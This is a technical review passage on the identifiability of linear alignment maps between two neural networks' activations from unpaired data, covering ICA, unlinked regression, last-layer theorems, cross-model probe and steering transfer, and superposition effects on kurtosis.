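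Theorem 2 covers the case where both data sets have the same mixing matrix. One projection Q then serves both, so the coordinates agree automatically and neither (a) nor (b) is needed. The theorem still requires a version of modality variability. It suits a single network that processes two kinds of input, but not two networks with unrelated coordinates. (A third theorem replaces (a) and (b) with a small number of paired samples.)

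All these results assume we know the number of shared sources, whereas the method of Sturma and colleagues determines it from the data. According to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a tutorial on finding shared components, later work removes the need to know the number in advance by requiring the learned representations to be sparse.

### Experiments with matched projections

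Timilsina and colleagues first tested Theorem 1 on synthetic data with two shared sources, and with one private source and 100,000 samples in each data set. In the test of (a), one shared source was a mixture of three Gaussians and the other had a gamma distribution. The private source had a Laplace distribution in one data set and a uniform distribution in the other. The two projections returned the same rotated and rescaled version of the shared sources, as the theorem predicts, and a similar test of (b) also succeeded. These tests confirm the theory, but each data set had only three sources, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would work with thousands.

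They also tried to translate words between languages. Each language had 200,000 word vectors with 300 coordinates, and they assumed 256 shared sources. For each of 1,500 test words, they found the most similar vector in the other language, using a score that corrects for vectors that are close to many others, and checked whether it belonged to a correct translation. Averaged over 14 language directions, their method found a correct translation 54.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for an earlier method that also matched distributions. Their method reached 74.9% from English to Spanish but only 22.8% from English to Vietnamese, where the earlier method reached 7.7%.

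This experiment used the model in Theorem 2, which has one mixing matrix for both languages, so the vectors for a word and its translation can differ only within a subspace of at most 44 dimensions. The other 256 dimensions belong to the shared sources. Word vectors trained separately for each language would not normally have this property, because their coordinates are arbitrary. The result is therefore weak evidence about aligning two unrelated spaces.

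Theorem 2 fits the image experiments better, where a single CLIP network processed both data sets. The task was to classify images of one kind, such as webcam pictures, using labels for images of another kind, such as product photographs. Adding the projection raised average accuracy from 91.2% to 93.0% on one benchmark and from 85.0% to 87.2% on another.

Without extra structure such as a common mixing matrix, the method was less reliable. Timilsina and colleagues report that the basic criterion "often struggles to produce sensible results in some applications". They suspect that their real data did not satisfy (a) or (b). The cause could also have been a failure of modality variability or of the optimization, and their results do not distinguish between these explanations. Their theorems also assume unlimited data, so they do not show how many samples the method needs.

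### Unlinked regression

Statisticians study a closely related problem called unlinked linear regression, in which predictors and responses come from separate files and nobody knows which belong together. If the predictors are the first network's coordinates and the response is one coordinate of the second network, the unknown coefficients are one row of M. We could therefore try to recover M one row at a time.

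*Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression* (Balabdaoui, Slawski and Steffani, 2025) reviews when a single response is enough to recover the coefficients. If the predictors are independent and share one non-Gaussian distribution with finite moments of every order, a theorem from 1939 shows that the response determines the coefficients up to order and sign. Gaussian predictors are again an exception. With two independent Gaussian predictors of mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both give a Gaussian response with variance 25, as does any other pair whose squares sum to 25. The same problem arises for any predictors, Gaussian or not, whose joint distribution is unchanged by every rotation.

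Recovery can also fail when the predictors have different distributions. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be independent gamma variables with the same scale and with shapes 1, 2 and 3. These sources meet Condition C1 of Sturma and colleagues, since they are asymmetric and no two have the same distribution after standardizing. But s₁ + s₂ has the same distribution as s₃. If a coordinate of the second network equals s₃, we cannot determine from its distribution whether it represents s₃ or s₁ + s₂. Balabdaoui and colleagues prove that the coefficients are unique for independent gamma predictors together with one Gaussian predictor whose mean is not zero, provided that no two different sets of gamma shapes have the same sum. The shapes in this example violate that condition because 1 + 2 = 3, but replacing the 3 with a 4 would satisfy it.

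Using several responses together removes this ambiguity. A wrong set of coefficients must then reproduce how the coordinates vary together, as well as the distribution of each one. Balabdaoui and colleagues point out that the earlier theorem on overcomplete ICA then applies. Under its conditions, two or more responses determine the coefficient matrix up to the order and signs of its columns. They give an example with three responses in which the rows are identifiable together in this sense, although none is identifiable alone. Aligning a network one coordinate at a time would therefore discard information that can make the map identifiable.

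This result also covers one kind of superposition. Suppose the first network represents every source without superposition, so ICA can recover them, but the second network has fewer coordinates than sources. We can treat the recovered sources as predictors and the second network's coordinates as responses. If the sources also satisfy C1, their distributions determine the order and signs, and the map from the first network to the second is unique, although there is no map in the opposite direction.

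Unlinked regression also allows for noise in the responses, as long as we know its distribution. If two sets of coefficients give different response distributions without noise, they still do with most common types of noise.

A fit that steadily improves with more data is no evidence that the coefficients are correct, because the coefficients may not be unique. *Deconvolution in unlinked linear models* (Balabdaoui, Di Noia and Durot, 2025) proves that a standard estimator approaches the set of all coefficients that fit. In the Gaussian example, its estimates would approach the circle of radius 5 but need not settle on the true point (3, 4). Under stronger conditions, the distance from the estimate to this set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples.

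### What each theorem assumes and delivers

| Result | Main assumptions | Private sources? | What unpaired data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA and matching (Sturma and colleagues) | All sources independent and asymmetric, with different distributions | Yes | M on the shared sources, and each source's direction |
| Mean independence (Ribot and colleagues) | No source's value changes another's average, apart from special cases | Not applicable | Directions in each network, but not how they correspond |
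| Symmetry criterion (Gulrajani and Hashimoto) | No linear symmetry | No | M |
| Third moments (Gulrajani and Hashimoto) | Full rank, and a unique decomposition with different weights | No | M |
| Theorem 1, first part (Timilsina and colleagues) | Modality variability | Yes | The shared subspace |
| Theorem 1 with (a) or (b) (Timilsina and colleagues) | Modality variability, and shared sources that are independent or fill a box | Yes | M on the shared sources |
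| Theorem 2 (Timilsina and colleagues) | Modality variability and equal mixing matrices | Yes | The shared subspace, in the same coordinates |
| Regression with several responses (Balabdaoui and colleagues) | Independent, non-Gaussian predictors, and no two columns on one line | No | Coefficients, up to order and sign |

These assumptions also differ in whether a laboratory can check them. A laboratory can look for linear symmetries in its own network's activations without any data from the other network. But modality variability depends on how the two networks' private sources compare, and the laboratory cannot use unpaired data to rule out a coincidence between those sources, such as the one described earlier between rhyming verse and tabs in computer code.

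## Are the representations of two networks linearly related?

Most of the theorems on unpaired data assume that an exact linear alignment map M exists. If it doesn't, an algorithm can still return a matrix that matches the two distributions fairly well, but the theorems give no reason to trust it. Support for the assumption could come from proofs about what training forces two networks to have in common, or from experiments that fit a matrix to paired activations and test it on new inputs.

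### Identical predictions fix the last layer

Roeder and colleagues consider networks that give output y on input x the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The vector f(x) is the activation just before the final linear layer, and g(y) is a vector that the network has learned for output y. In GPT-2 the outputs are the possible next tokens, and in an image classifier they are the class labels.

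Suppose a second network, with vectors f′(x) and g′(y), gives the same probabilities on every input. Dividing the probability of y by that of a reference output y₀ cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

If activations have d coordinates, we can write this equation for d different outputs y and collect the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, and likewise L′ for the second network. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

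f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x).

The matrix multiplying f(x) is the alignment map, and it is the same for every input. For example, say the output vectors for three tokens are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network and (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. If both networks give the second and third tokens log probabilities that exceed that of the first by 2 and 3, the first network's activation must be (2, 3) and the second's must be (2, 1).

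Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L′ be invertible the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 outputs for d coordinates. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens, so it has enough outputs, but a classifier with 10 classes and 100 coordinates has too few. The theorem also requires both networks to have the same number of coordinates. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a later extension covers networks with different numbers.

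The formula for the map contains only output vectors. Two laboratories whose models had the same vocabulary and the same predictions could therefore compute it from the final weight matrices, pairing the vectors by token, without running either model on any text. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a practical version, which fits a linear map between the output vectors of two models by least squares. It used such maps to move steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model, where they mostly had effects similar to the originals. Our two laboratories have stored only activations, so they can't use this method.

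The proof doesn't constrain earlier layers. Suppose we replace every coordinate h of a middle layer with h³ and have the next layer begin by taking cube roots. The predictions don't change, but the new middle activations are not a linear function of the old ones. Ordinary layers can't easily take cube roots, which is a reason to hope that the middle layers of real networks are linearly related, but the theorem doesn't use this limitation.

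Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly. They first reduced each layer to its leading principal components, because the many other dimensions are noisy and can correlate by chance. The last layer correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did. In experiments with image models, the correlation rose with longer training, more data and larger networks.

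### Nearly identical predictions are not enough

Separately trained networks never agree exactly, so the theorem is useful only if small differences in prediction imply small departures from linearity. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this is not always so. They measure differences in prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference between two networks' log probabilities, weighting each output by its probability under one of them.

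In a small version of their construction, two image classifiers each use two-dimensional representations and four labels. In the first classifier, the output vectors for "cat", "dog", "ship" and "truck" point north, east, south and west. The second classifier swaps "dog" and "ship". Every output vector has length 10, and every image's activation has length 1 and points along the vector for the correct label. Both classifiers give the correct label a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005.

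No linear map relates the two classifiers' activations. Cat and ship images have opposite activations in the first classifier, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second they are at right angles. Adding an offset to the map doesn't help. As the output vectors get longer, the divergence approaches zero while the activations do not change. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

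The two classifiers disagree only about improbable labels. For a cat image, the first gives "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "ship", and the second does the reverse. Both labels have probabilities below 1 in 20,000, so the disagreement barely affects the KL divergence. But the proof for identical predictions uses the probability ratios between all outputs, even very unlikely ones. Language models can have the same problem, because usually only a few next tokens are plausible.

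Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how much the differences in log probability vary across inputs and across outputs, with improbable outputs counting as much as probable ones. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the two representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of coordinates in each representation. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), or about 0.00065 for 768 coordinates. Even their image classifiers with two-dimensional representations, trained on real images, were too far apart for it to apply.

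Two of those classifiers, trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The cluster of truck images lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other. This resembles the construction, but the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so they are better evidence about equal performance than about nearly equal predictions. Representing ten classes in two dimensions also leaves unusual freedom in how to order them. In simulations with simpler data, wider networks had distributions closer to each other and more similar representations.

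### Two networks and the same latent variables

Two networks are also linearly related if each recovers the same latent variables of the data up to a linear map. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss can do this. They assume that the latent variables form a vector z on a sphere and that each class c has a central vector v_c. The density of z within class c is proportional to exp(αv_c · z), so points cluster around the center equally tightly in every class. They also assume that an unknown function turns z into an image without losing information.

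If the classes are equally common, the true log odds of class c against a reference class c₀ are α(v_c − v_c₀) · z. A perfectly trained classifier has the same log odds, which it computes as (g(c) − g(c₀)) · f(x). Setting these expressions equal gives the equation of Roeder and colleagues with αz in place of the second network's activation, so f(x) is a linear function of z. Two classifiers could therefore be linearly related even if they had different sets of labels, provided that both sets met the assumptions. This result depends on a strong assumption about the data, which nobody can check directly because the latent variables are unobserved.

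### Theory for middle layers

Nielsen and colleagues described the identifiability of middle layers as an open problem. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for repeated trainings of one model. The result assumes that every optimal training run produces the same outputs, and that the layers after the chosen one nearly preserve distances, stretching or shrinking small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The activations at the chosen layer then agree across runs up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The square root is about 0.14 when L is 1% and 0.46 when L is 10%, so the bound grows quickly with even slight distortion.

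Assuming that two representations differ by a rotation is much stronger than assuming that they are linearly related. Gulrajani and Hashimoto showed that if M is orthogonal, the covariances and the signs of asymmetry can be enough to find it. Nelson and colleagues instead apply whitening and ICA, which determine the coordinates up to order and sign. They prove that a small initial error stays small through both steps, up to constants that depend on the data's covariance and the ICA method. Matching the coordinates of two networks would still require something like Sturma and colleagues' comparison of source distributions.

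The later layers of a language model probably do not preserve distances. Two texts can differ in many ways that a middle layer represents and still have the same likely next token, and the later layers then shrink the difference between them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but note that several common regularization methods push networks towards it.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reach a stronger conclusion from different assumptions. They study layers that apply a linear map, followed by a nonlinear function on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a linear map plus an offset exactly relates two networks at each of two adjacent layers, then every coordinate that the task uses in the earlier layer must match a coordinate in the other network, up to order and scale. The task uses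 a coordinate if that coordinate's nonlinearity affects the next layer.

ReLU leaves a kink wherever a coordinate crosses zero. Suppose one network applies ReLU to z₁ and z₂, while another applies it to z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Before ReLU, a linear map relates these coordinates. Afterwards, the first network's values have kinks along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, and the second's have kinks along the diagonals. A linear map can't move a kink, so the next layers cannot be linearly related. If a layer has 3,000 coordinates and solving the task well requires at least 2,000 of them, at least two-thirds of the coordinates must match.

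Yamins and Nayebi prove that alignment at a final layer spreads backwards through the network, to explain why adjacent layers would be linearly related. In principle, this could extend the theorem of Roeder and colleagues from the last layer to earlier ones. The result requires minimal networks, which have no redundant units, and it fails only for a set of weights with probability zero. They point out that training does not pick weights at random, so it could in principle favor these exceptions.

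When alignment is only approximate, the guarantee weakens with each layer. If an error can double at each layer going backward, ten layers multiply the squared mismatch in the bound by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large language models are probably not far from minimal because adding capacity still improves them, but this evidence is indirect.

The theory also depends on where one reads the activations. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Linear alignment can spread through the residual stream, but the individual coordinates need not match between the two networks. Individual units match only inside the feed-forward blocks, and attention heads match in a similar way. A laboratory that stored the residual stream should therefore expect a general matrix M at best to relate the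 two networks, while one that stored feed-forward activations might find that the units are only reordered and rescaled. For small image networks trained from different seeds, Yamins and Nayebi reproduce an earlier result in which activations were close to linearly related just before each nonlinearity and much less so just after it.

### Explained variance and preserved function

Experiments can score a fitted map by the share of variance it explains in the second network's activations, or by whether something useful, such as a feature detector, still works after the map is applied. These two scores can disagree completely. If 99% of the variance lies along a direction irrelevant to the task and 1% along the direction for "French", a map that captures only the irrelevant direction explains 99% of the variance but loses "French". A French detector would transfer perfectly through a map that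 captures only the "French" direction, even though that map explains just 1% of the variance.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) compared several maps on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models processed the same prompts, and the maps had to predict the target model's activation at the last token of each prompt. The training set had 1,030 conversations, and the test set had 300 other prompts.

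One baseline, Command-V, pairs layers at the same relative depth and fits a linear regression for each pair. A second baseline, Relative Depth, keeps this pairing but replaces the regression with a trained projection followed by a small nonlinear network. Sudakov and colleagues' method, MATCHA, also learns how to combine several source layers for each target layer. A fourth method, HOT, matches features and layers by optimal transport.

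They measured how often the predicted activation's nearest neighbor was the true activation for the same prompt. A random guess among 300 prompts would be right 0.3% of the time. They also took a linear probe, trained on the target model to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, and applied it to mapped activations from the source model. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. For models of similar size, the results were:

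| Method | Correct nearest neighbor | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HOT | 3.0% | 0.642 |
| Command-V (linear) | 54.1% | 0.589 |
| Relative Depth | 72.7% | 0.646 |
| MATCHA | 83.3% | 0.683 |

The linear maps clearly carry over a lot. However, HOT was far worse at retrieving prompts and still better at transferring the probe, so a good score on one measure is poor evidence about the other.

Too little data may explain part of the gap between Command-V and the nonlinear methods, so the gap does not by itself show that the true relation is nonlinear. A linear map from Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 coordinates has more unknowns per output coordinate than there were training conversations, which may account for some of the regression's errors. The nonlinear methods also share one projection across all layers, which gives them more examples to learn it from.

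A map can also get a high nearest-neighbor score while leaving a large residual. For example, if the targets have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and the map explains only 20% of the variance, the squared distance from a prediction to its true target would be about 800, against about 1,200 to a wrong one. Nearest-neighbor search would then nearly always find the right prompt among 300. Retrieval is harder with real activations, because their variance is concentrated in fewer dimensions, but a high score still doesn't show that the residual is small.

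### Moving probes and steering vectors

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer 44% of the way through each model. They fitted the maps on neutral text using ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. They then tested the maps on truthfulness and sentiment, neither of which they had used for fitting.

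Steering vectors and probes transfer between models by different formulas. A steering vector v is a change in activation, so any constant offset in the map cancels and v becomes Mv. However, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the offset when moving steering vectors from smaller to larger models. A probe computes a score w · x from an activation x of the first model. If a reverse map N recovers x from the second model's activation y as Ny, the score becomes w · Ny, so the probe for the second model is Nᵀw. In an exact linear model with invertible M, N is M⁻¹. With real models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the forward and reverse maps separately.

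The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUC of 0.90, the transferred probe would have an AUC of 0.82 to 0.86. Sadeghi and Becker also transferred steering vectors, which they computed as the difference between the mean activations for the two classes. Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, the steering vectors kept less of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. This tendency is consistent but not conclusive, because the criteria they had set in advance left nine of the 12 comparisons undecided.

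Even within one model, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered the model, so a label may not belong to a single direction. Transferring a label for detecting French may require a different vector from transferring one for producing French, and a linear map may preserve one vector better than the other.

Steering results also vary by concept. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, most language-switching vectors lost either almost none or almost all of their effect when transferred. Every language used the same linear map, so an average score for that map would describe few of the individual cases.

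*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests a stricter relation, allowing only an orthogonal map. It fits the map to one set of concept vectors from two models, then steers one model with mapped vectors for other concepts. The controls include random directions and a map fitted to deliberately mismatched concepts. The paper concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. This result covers only a chosen set of concept vectors, so the full activations could still differ in many other ways.

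### Which layers correspond

A poor fit can mean that two layers are not linearly related, or that one has chosen the wrong pair. The layer weights that Sudakov and colleagues learned broadly matched layers at similar relative depths. But each target layer was matched to a band of neighboring source layers, and using only one source layer worsened every retrieval measure. The bands were less clear for model pairs that included Gemma, which also had the lowest alignment scores.

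This fits how transformers work, since each layer adds to the same residual stream and neighboring layers have much in common. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version of their theorem in which the counterparts of one layer's coordinates are spread over several nearby layers. But MATCHA's weights change with the input, so it would not be a single fixed linear map even without its nonlinear network. Two laboratories that each stored one middle layer could have chosen layers that are only partly related, and they would have no paired prompts to check this.

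### How large is the residual?

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a model that separates the reasons why a linear map might fail. They write an activation as

x = A(z ⊙ m) + η,

where z records which features are present and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector z is the same for every network, but the strengths m, the matrix A and the noise η depend on the network. A change of matrix from A to B is harmless if both are invertible, since a linear map can undo it. Differences in strength are not. If "French" has the value 1 for every French text in one network, but 2 for formal and 1 for informal French in another, no multiple of the first value gives the second.

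Bangachev and colleagues measured similarity by checking whether the same inputs were nearest neighbors in both networks, which doesn't require fitting a map. SAE values often agreed better than the activations they were computed from, as one would expect if networks are more alike in which features are present than in how strongly they represent them. Agreement between language models and text-embedding models was higher for common words. This was consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times as much noise. Whether two networks look linearly related may therefore depend on the text as well as the models.

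We cannot calculate the share of unexplained variance from the scores for retrieval, probes and steering. As a rough guide, the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues left about 40% of the variance unexplained when predicting one model's activations from another's. It used a sparse, nonlinear encoder, so an unrestricted linear map might do better or worse.

Representations are most likely to be nearly linearly related at the last layer of models that share a vocabulary and make very similar predictions, including for improbable tokens. Among the different sizes of GPT-2, the relation is closer to linear at the last layer than at earlier layers. Between middle layers of models from different families, a linear map can preserve most of what a probe detects, but steering is less reliable and the map may leave much of the variance unexplained. In that case, M does not transform one network's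 marginal distribution exactly into the other's, even if both laboratories sampled their documents from the same population.

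## Do real activations have the sources that the theorems require?

Even when a linear map closely relates two networks, unpaired data can reveal it only if the sources satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Researchers can't observe a network's sources directly, so they study concepts they vary by hand, SAE latents, or ICA components, any of which may differ from the sources.

### Features that occur together

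Language breaks the independence assumption. For example, text about Christmas is more likely than other text to mention December. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia corpus, then trained small autoencoders to compress these records. In strongly compressed models, words that occurred together had related directions. The twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to "December".

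Nested features are a much bigger problem for ICA than rare features that exclude each other. Suppose a "dog" feature is active on 1% of tokens, and a "poodle" feature is active on a tenth of those tokens and nowhere else. Their correlation is about 0.31. ICA makes its outputs uncorrelated, so it can't return both features. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and never on the same one, their correlation is only −0.001, because independent features this rare would coincide on just one token in a million anyway.

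Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, measured dependence among SAE latents in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted an Ising model to which latents were active at the same time, which gives every pair of latents a coupling. Given the states of all the other latents, the coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Groups of strongly coupled latents matched concepts such as temperature, color and political bias. The size of a coupling is not a measure of how much trouble it causes for ICA, since latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would have a strongly negative coupling despite their tiny correlation.

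*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one latent from whether another fired on the same sample. Linking the top 1% of pairs produced 814 clusters of at least four latents. Every data set has a top 1%, so the number of clusters is a poor measure of how strong the dependence is.

SAE training can also change the dependence that researchers are trying to measure. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a simulation with four features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE showed absorption, meaning that the general latent switched off where the specific one was active. Two features that occur together can therefore produce latents that are never active together.

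Even if a network's SAE latents looked nearly independent, this would be weak evidence that its features were, because SAEs can fail to separate correlated features. In a simulation in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE allowed too few latents per input mixed part of each correlated feature into the others' latents. In synthetic tests in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), an SAE clearly recovered the true features only if their co-occurrence stayed below a threshold.

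### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues varied one concept at a time in short texts and found that the days of the week lie around a loop in Llama's activation space. When they moved an activation gradually from the center of the "Wednesday" activations to the center of the "Thursday" activations, the model's output changed smoothly, so the model appears to use this shape. The SAEs split such shapes across several latents. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

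A loop needs at least two coordinates, and they depend on each other. On a circle, when one coordinate is at its maximum, the other must be zero. ICA may also be unable to single out one pair of axes. If the seven days of the week were equally common and evenly spaced on a circle, every moment of their projection up to the sixth would be the same in all directions, so kurtosis, which uses the fourth moment, could not distinguish one axis from another.

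The alignment map would also be ambiguous, because turning such a circle by one-seventh leaves it unchanged. A map that sent Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on would fit the days perfectly. Dependence on other features can rule out the shifted map. For example, a "weekend" feature occurs mostly with Saturday and Sunday, so turning the circle would match it with the wrong days.

### More features than dimensions

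The rank condition fails if a network has more sources than coordinates. Most SAEs have many more latents than coordinates, but this alone is not evidence of superposition, because researchers choose the number of latents. A simpler argument is that GPT-2's embedding layer has only 768 coordinates to represent which of 50,257 tokens is present. If we count each token's identity as a separate feature, there are about 65 times as many features as coordinates.

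However, a network could represent each token by combining fewer properties, such as its meaning and first letter. The theorems depend on the number of sources, which may be much smaller than the number of features a person can name. For example, if each text mentions at most one animal, the feature "any animal" equals "dog" plus "any other animal", so two coordinates are enough to recover all three features.

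When the rank of the features' covariance matrix is no higher than the number of coordinates, a linear decoder can recover every feature exactly. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. If two networks represented the same features in this way, an exact linear map between them would exist despite superposition. In real text the covariance is only approximately low-rank, so some information is lost.

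ICA would not find the features themselves in this case, because they depend on each other. Methods that allow dependence may still require a mixing matrix with full column rank, as the one by Xu and colleagues does.

### How interference hides a sparse feature

Taken alone, an on–off feature active on 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 95. Not every feature is that rare. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) is about latents active on more than 10% of tokens. An on–off feature active on about 21% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of zero, so a search based on kurtosis would miss it.

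Superposition makes rare features look more Gaussian as well, because projecting an activation onto one feature's direction also picks up part of every other feature that isn't perpendicular to it. The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose that a network represents 16,384 independent features, each with variance 1, along random directions of length 1 in a 2,048-dimensional space. Projecting the activation onto the direction aᵢ of feature i gives

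fᵢ + Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)fⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other features. The square of aᵢ · aⱼ averages 1/2,048, so the other features add interference with a variance of about

16,383/2,048 ≈ 8.

The projection has a total variance of about 9, and the feature itself supplies only one-ninth of it. Fourth cumulants add up for independent variables, and the interference contributes very little to the total, because it is a sum of thousands of small terms. To get the excess kurtosis, we divide the fourth cumulant by the square of the variance. If the feature is binary and active 1% of the time, the result is

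95/9² ≈ 1.2.

The feature's direction still stands out, because a random direction has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.02 if all the features are of this kind. When the feature is active, the projection is also higher by about 3.6 standard deviations of the interference, so a simple threshold would detect most occurrences. But the distribution a laboratory sees along this direction mostly reflects interference, not the source.

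This matters when laboratories compare distributions across networks. With 4,096 coordinates instead of 2,048, the interference would have a variance of 4, and the same feature would have an excess kurtosis of 3.8. A direct comparison of the two projections would reject the correct match. The mismatch would be smaller between networks of the same width, but it wouldn't vanish. In each network, the feature's direction overlaps with the others by chance, which changes the kurtosis by about 2%. More data would not remove this difference, because it comes from the networks.

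Real features need not be independent or have equal variance, and both assumptions affect the kurtosis. A feature with ten times the average variance would keep an excess kurtosis of about 29. Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can reinforce the signal. In their linear model with a low-rank covariance, the interference is proportional to the feature itself, so it would not reduce the kurtosis.

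The assumption about random directions is easier to check. Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 30 models and found that their directions were closer to perpendicular in models with more dimensions. This fits the prediction that interference falls as networks get wider, although it doesn't confirm the exact numbers.

### What ICA finds in language models

Early attempts to apply ICA to network activations showed no gain in interpretability over SAEs, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that the software partly explains this result. They collected a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B and ran FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, on them.

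On the raw GPT-2 activations, FastICA converged in only two of the 12 layers. Liu and Han then scaled every activation to length 1, which reduced the influence of a few very large ones, and accepted a layer if at least 95% of its components had stopped changing. These changes gave usable results in ten layers. For the remaining layers, they repeatedly halved the number of components.

Scaling makes ICA more stable, but it is a problem for alignment. If y = Mx exactly, dividing x and y by their own lengths generally breaks the relation, because the ratio of the two lengths varies from token to token. The relation still holds if M is a rotation. A laboratory could use the scaled activations to find directions, but would have to estimate M from the raw ones.

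The components were non-Gaussian. In all three models, random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero, SAE directions had more, and ICA components had the most. Of 150 components that Liu and Han sampled at random, 149 had positive excess kurtosis, and the median for GPT-2 was about 24. This is far above the 1.2 in the calculation, perhaps because FastICA favors features with unusually high variance. FastICA also searches for high kurtosis, so the result for SAE directions is stronger evidence, since SAE training does not maximize it.

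Most of the components were interpretable. Annotators gave confident labels to 127 of the 150, and a second expert wrote new prompts to test those labels and found 121 fully supported. One component in GPT-2 responded to the word "after", and another to language about video games. ICA did about as well as public SAEs at predicting a text's category from only a few features. ICA did better when Liu and Han removed a few features to disrupt one category without affecting others, but SAEs caught up as more features were removed.

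ICA components overlapped only partly with SAE latents. In each of the three models, the middle example in the audited sample had a cosine of 0.42 to 0.44 with its closest SAE direction, and the best-matched examples reached 0.68 to 0.75. The worst Gemma example had a cosine of 0.09, about what one would expect from the closest of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions. ICA can return at most one component per coordinate, so under superposition it would miss many features even if every component it found were a true feature.

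None of this shows that the sources are independent. FastICA returns the most non-Gaussian uncorrelated directions it can find, whether or not independent sources exist. In GPT-2's embedding layer, for example, the token "bank" strongly activates one component for banks and mortgages and another for the letter B. Since "bank" always starts with B, two components that accurately tracked these properties could not be independent.

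Convergence also does not show that another run would find the same components, only that they stopped changing within one run. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports a direct test on text-embedding models, in which the components fitted from eight random starting points were highly similar on average. This is encouraging, given how much SAEs vary with the seed, but the test used final text embeddings rather than the internal activations of language models. Agreement across runs also shows only that the data have well-defined non-Gaussian directions, which dependent sources can produce as well.

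### How many features look alike?

Two features are unlikely to have exactly the same distribution, so the distinctness condition may well hold strictly, but the practical problem is distributions that are nearly the same. Liu and Han's random sample included only five components from layer 2 of GPT-2, and two of them had almost the same excess kurtosis (79 for the letter B and 80 for the fragment "en"). Layer 3 had another such pair (49 for the letter Z and 50 for the letter U). If the layer 2 pair were simple on–off features, sampling error alone could produce a gap of 1, even with a million independent tokens from each network. Components with equal kurtosis can still have different distributions, but a full layer has hundreds of components to tell apart.

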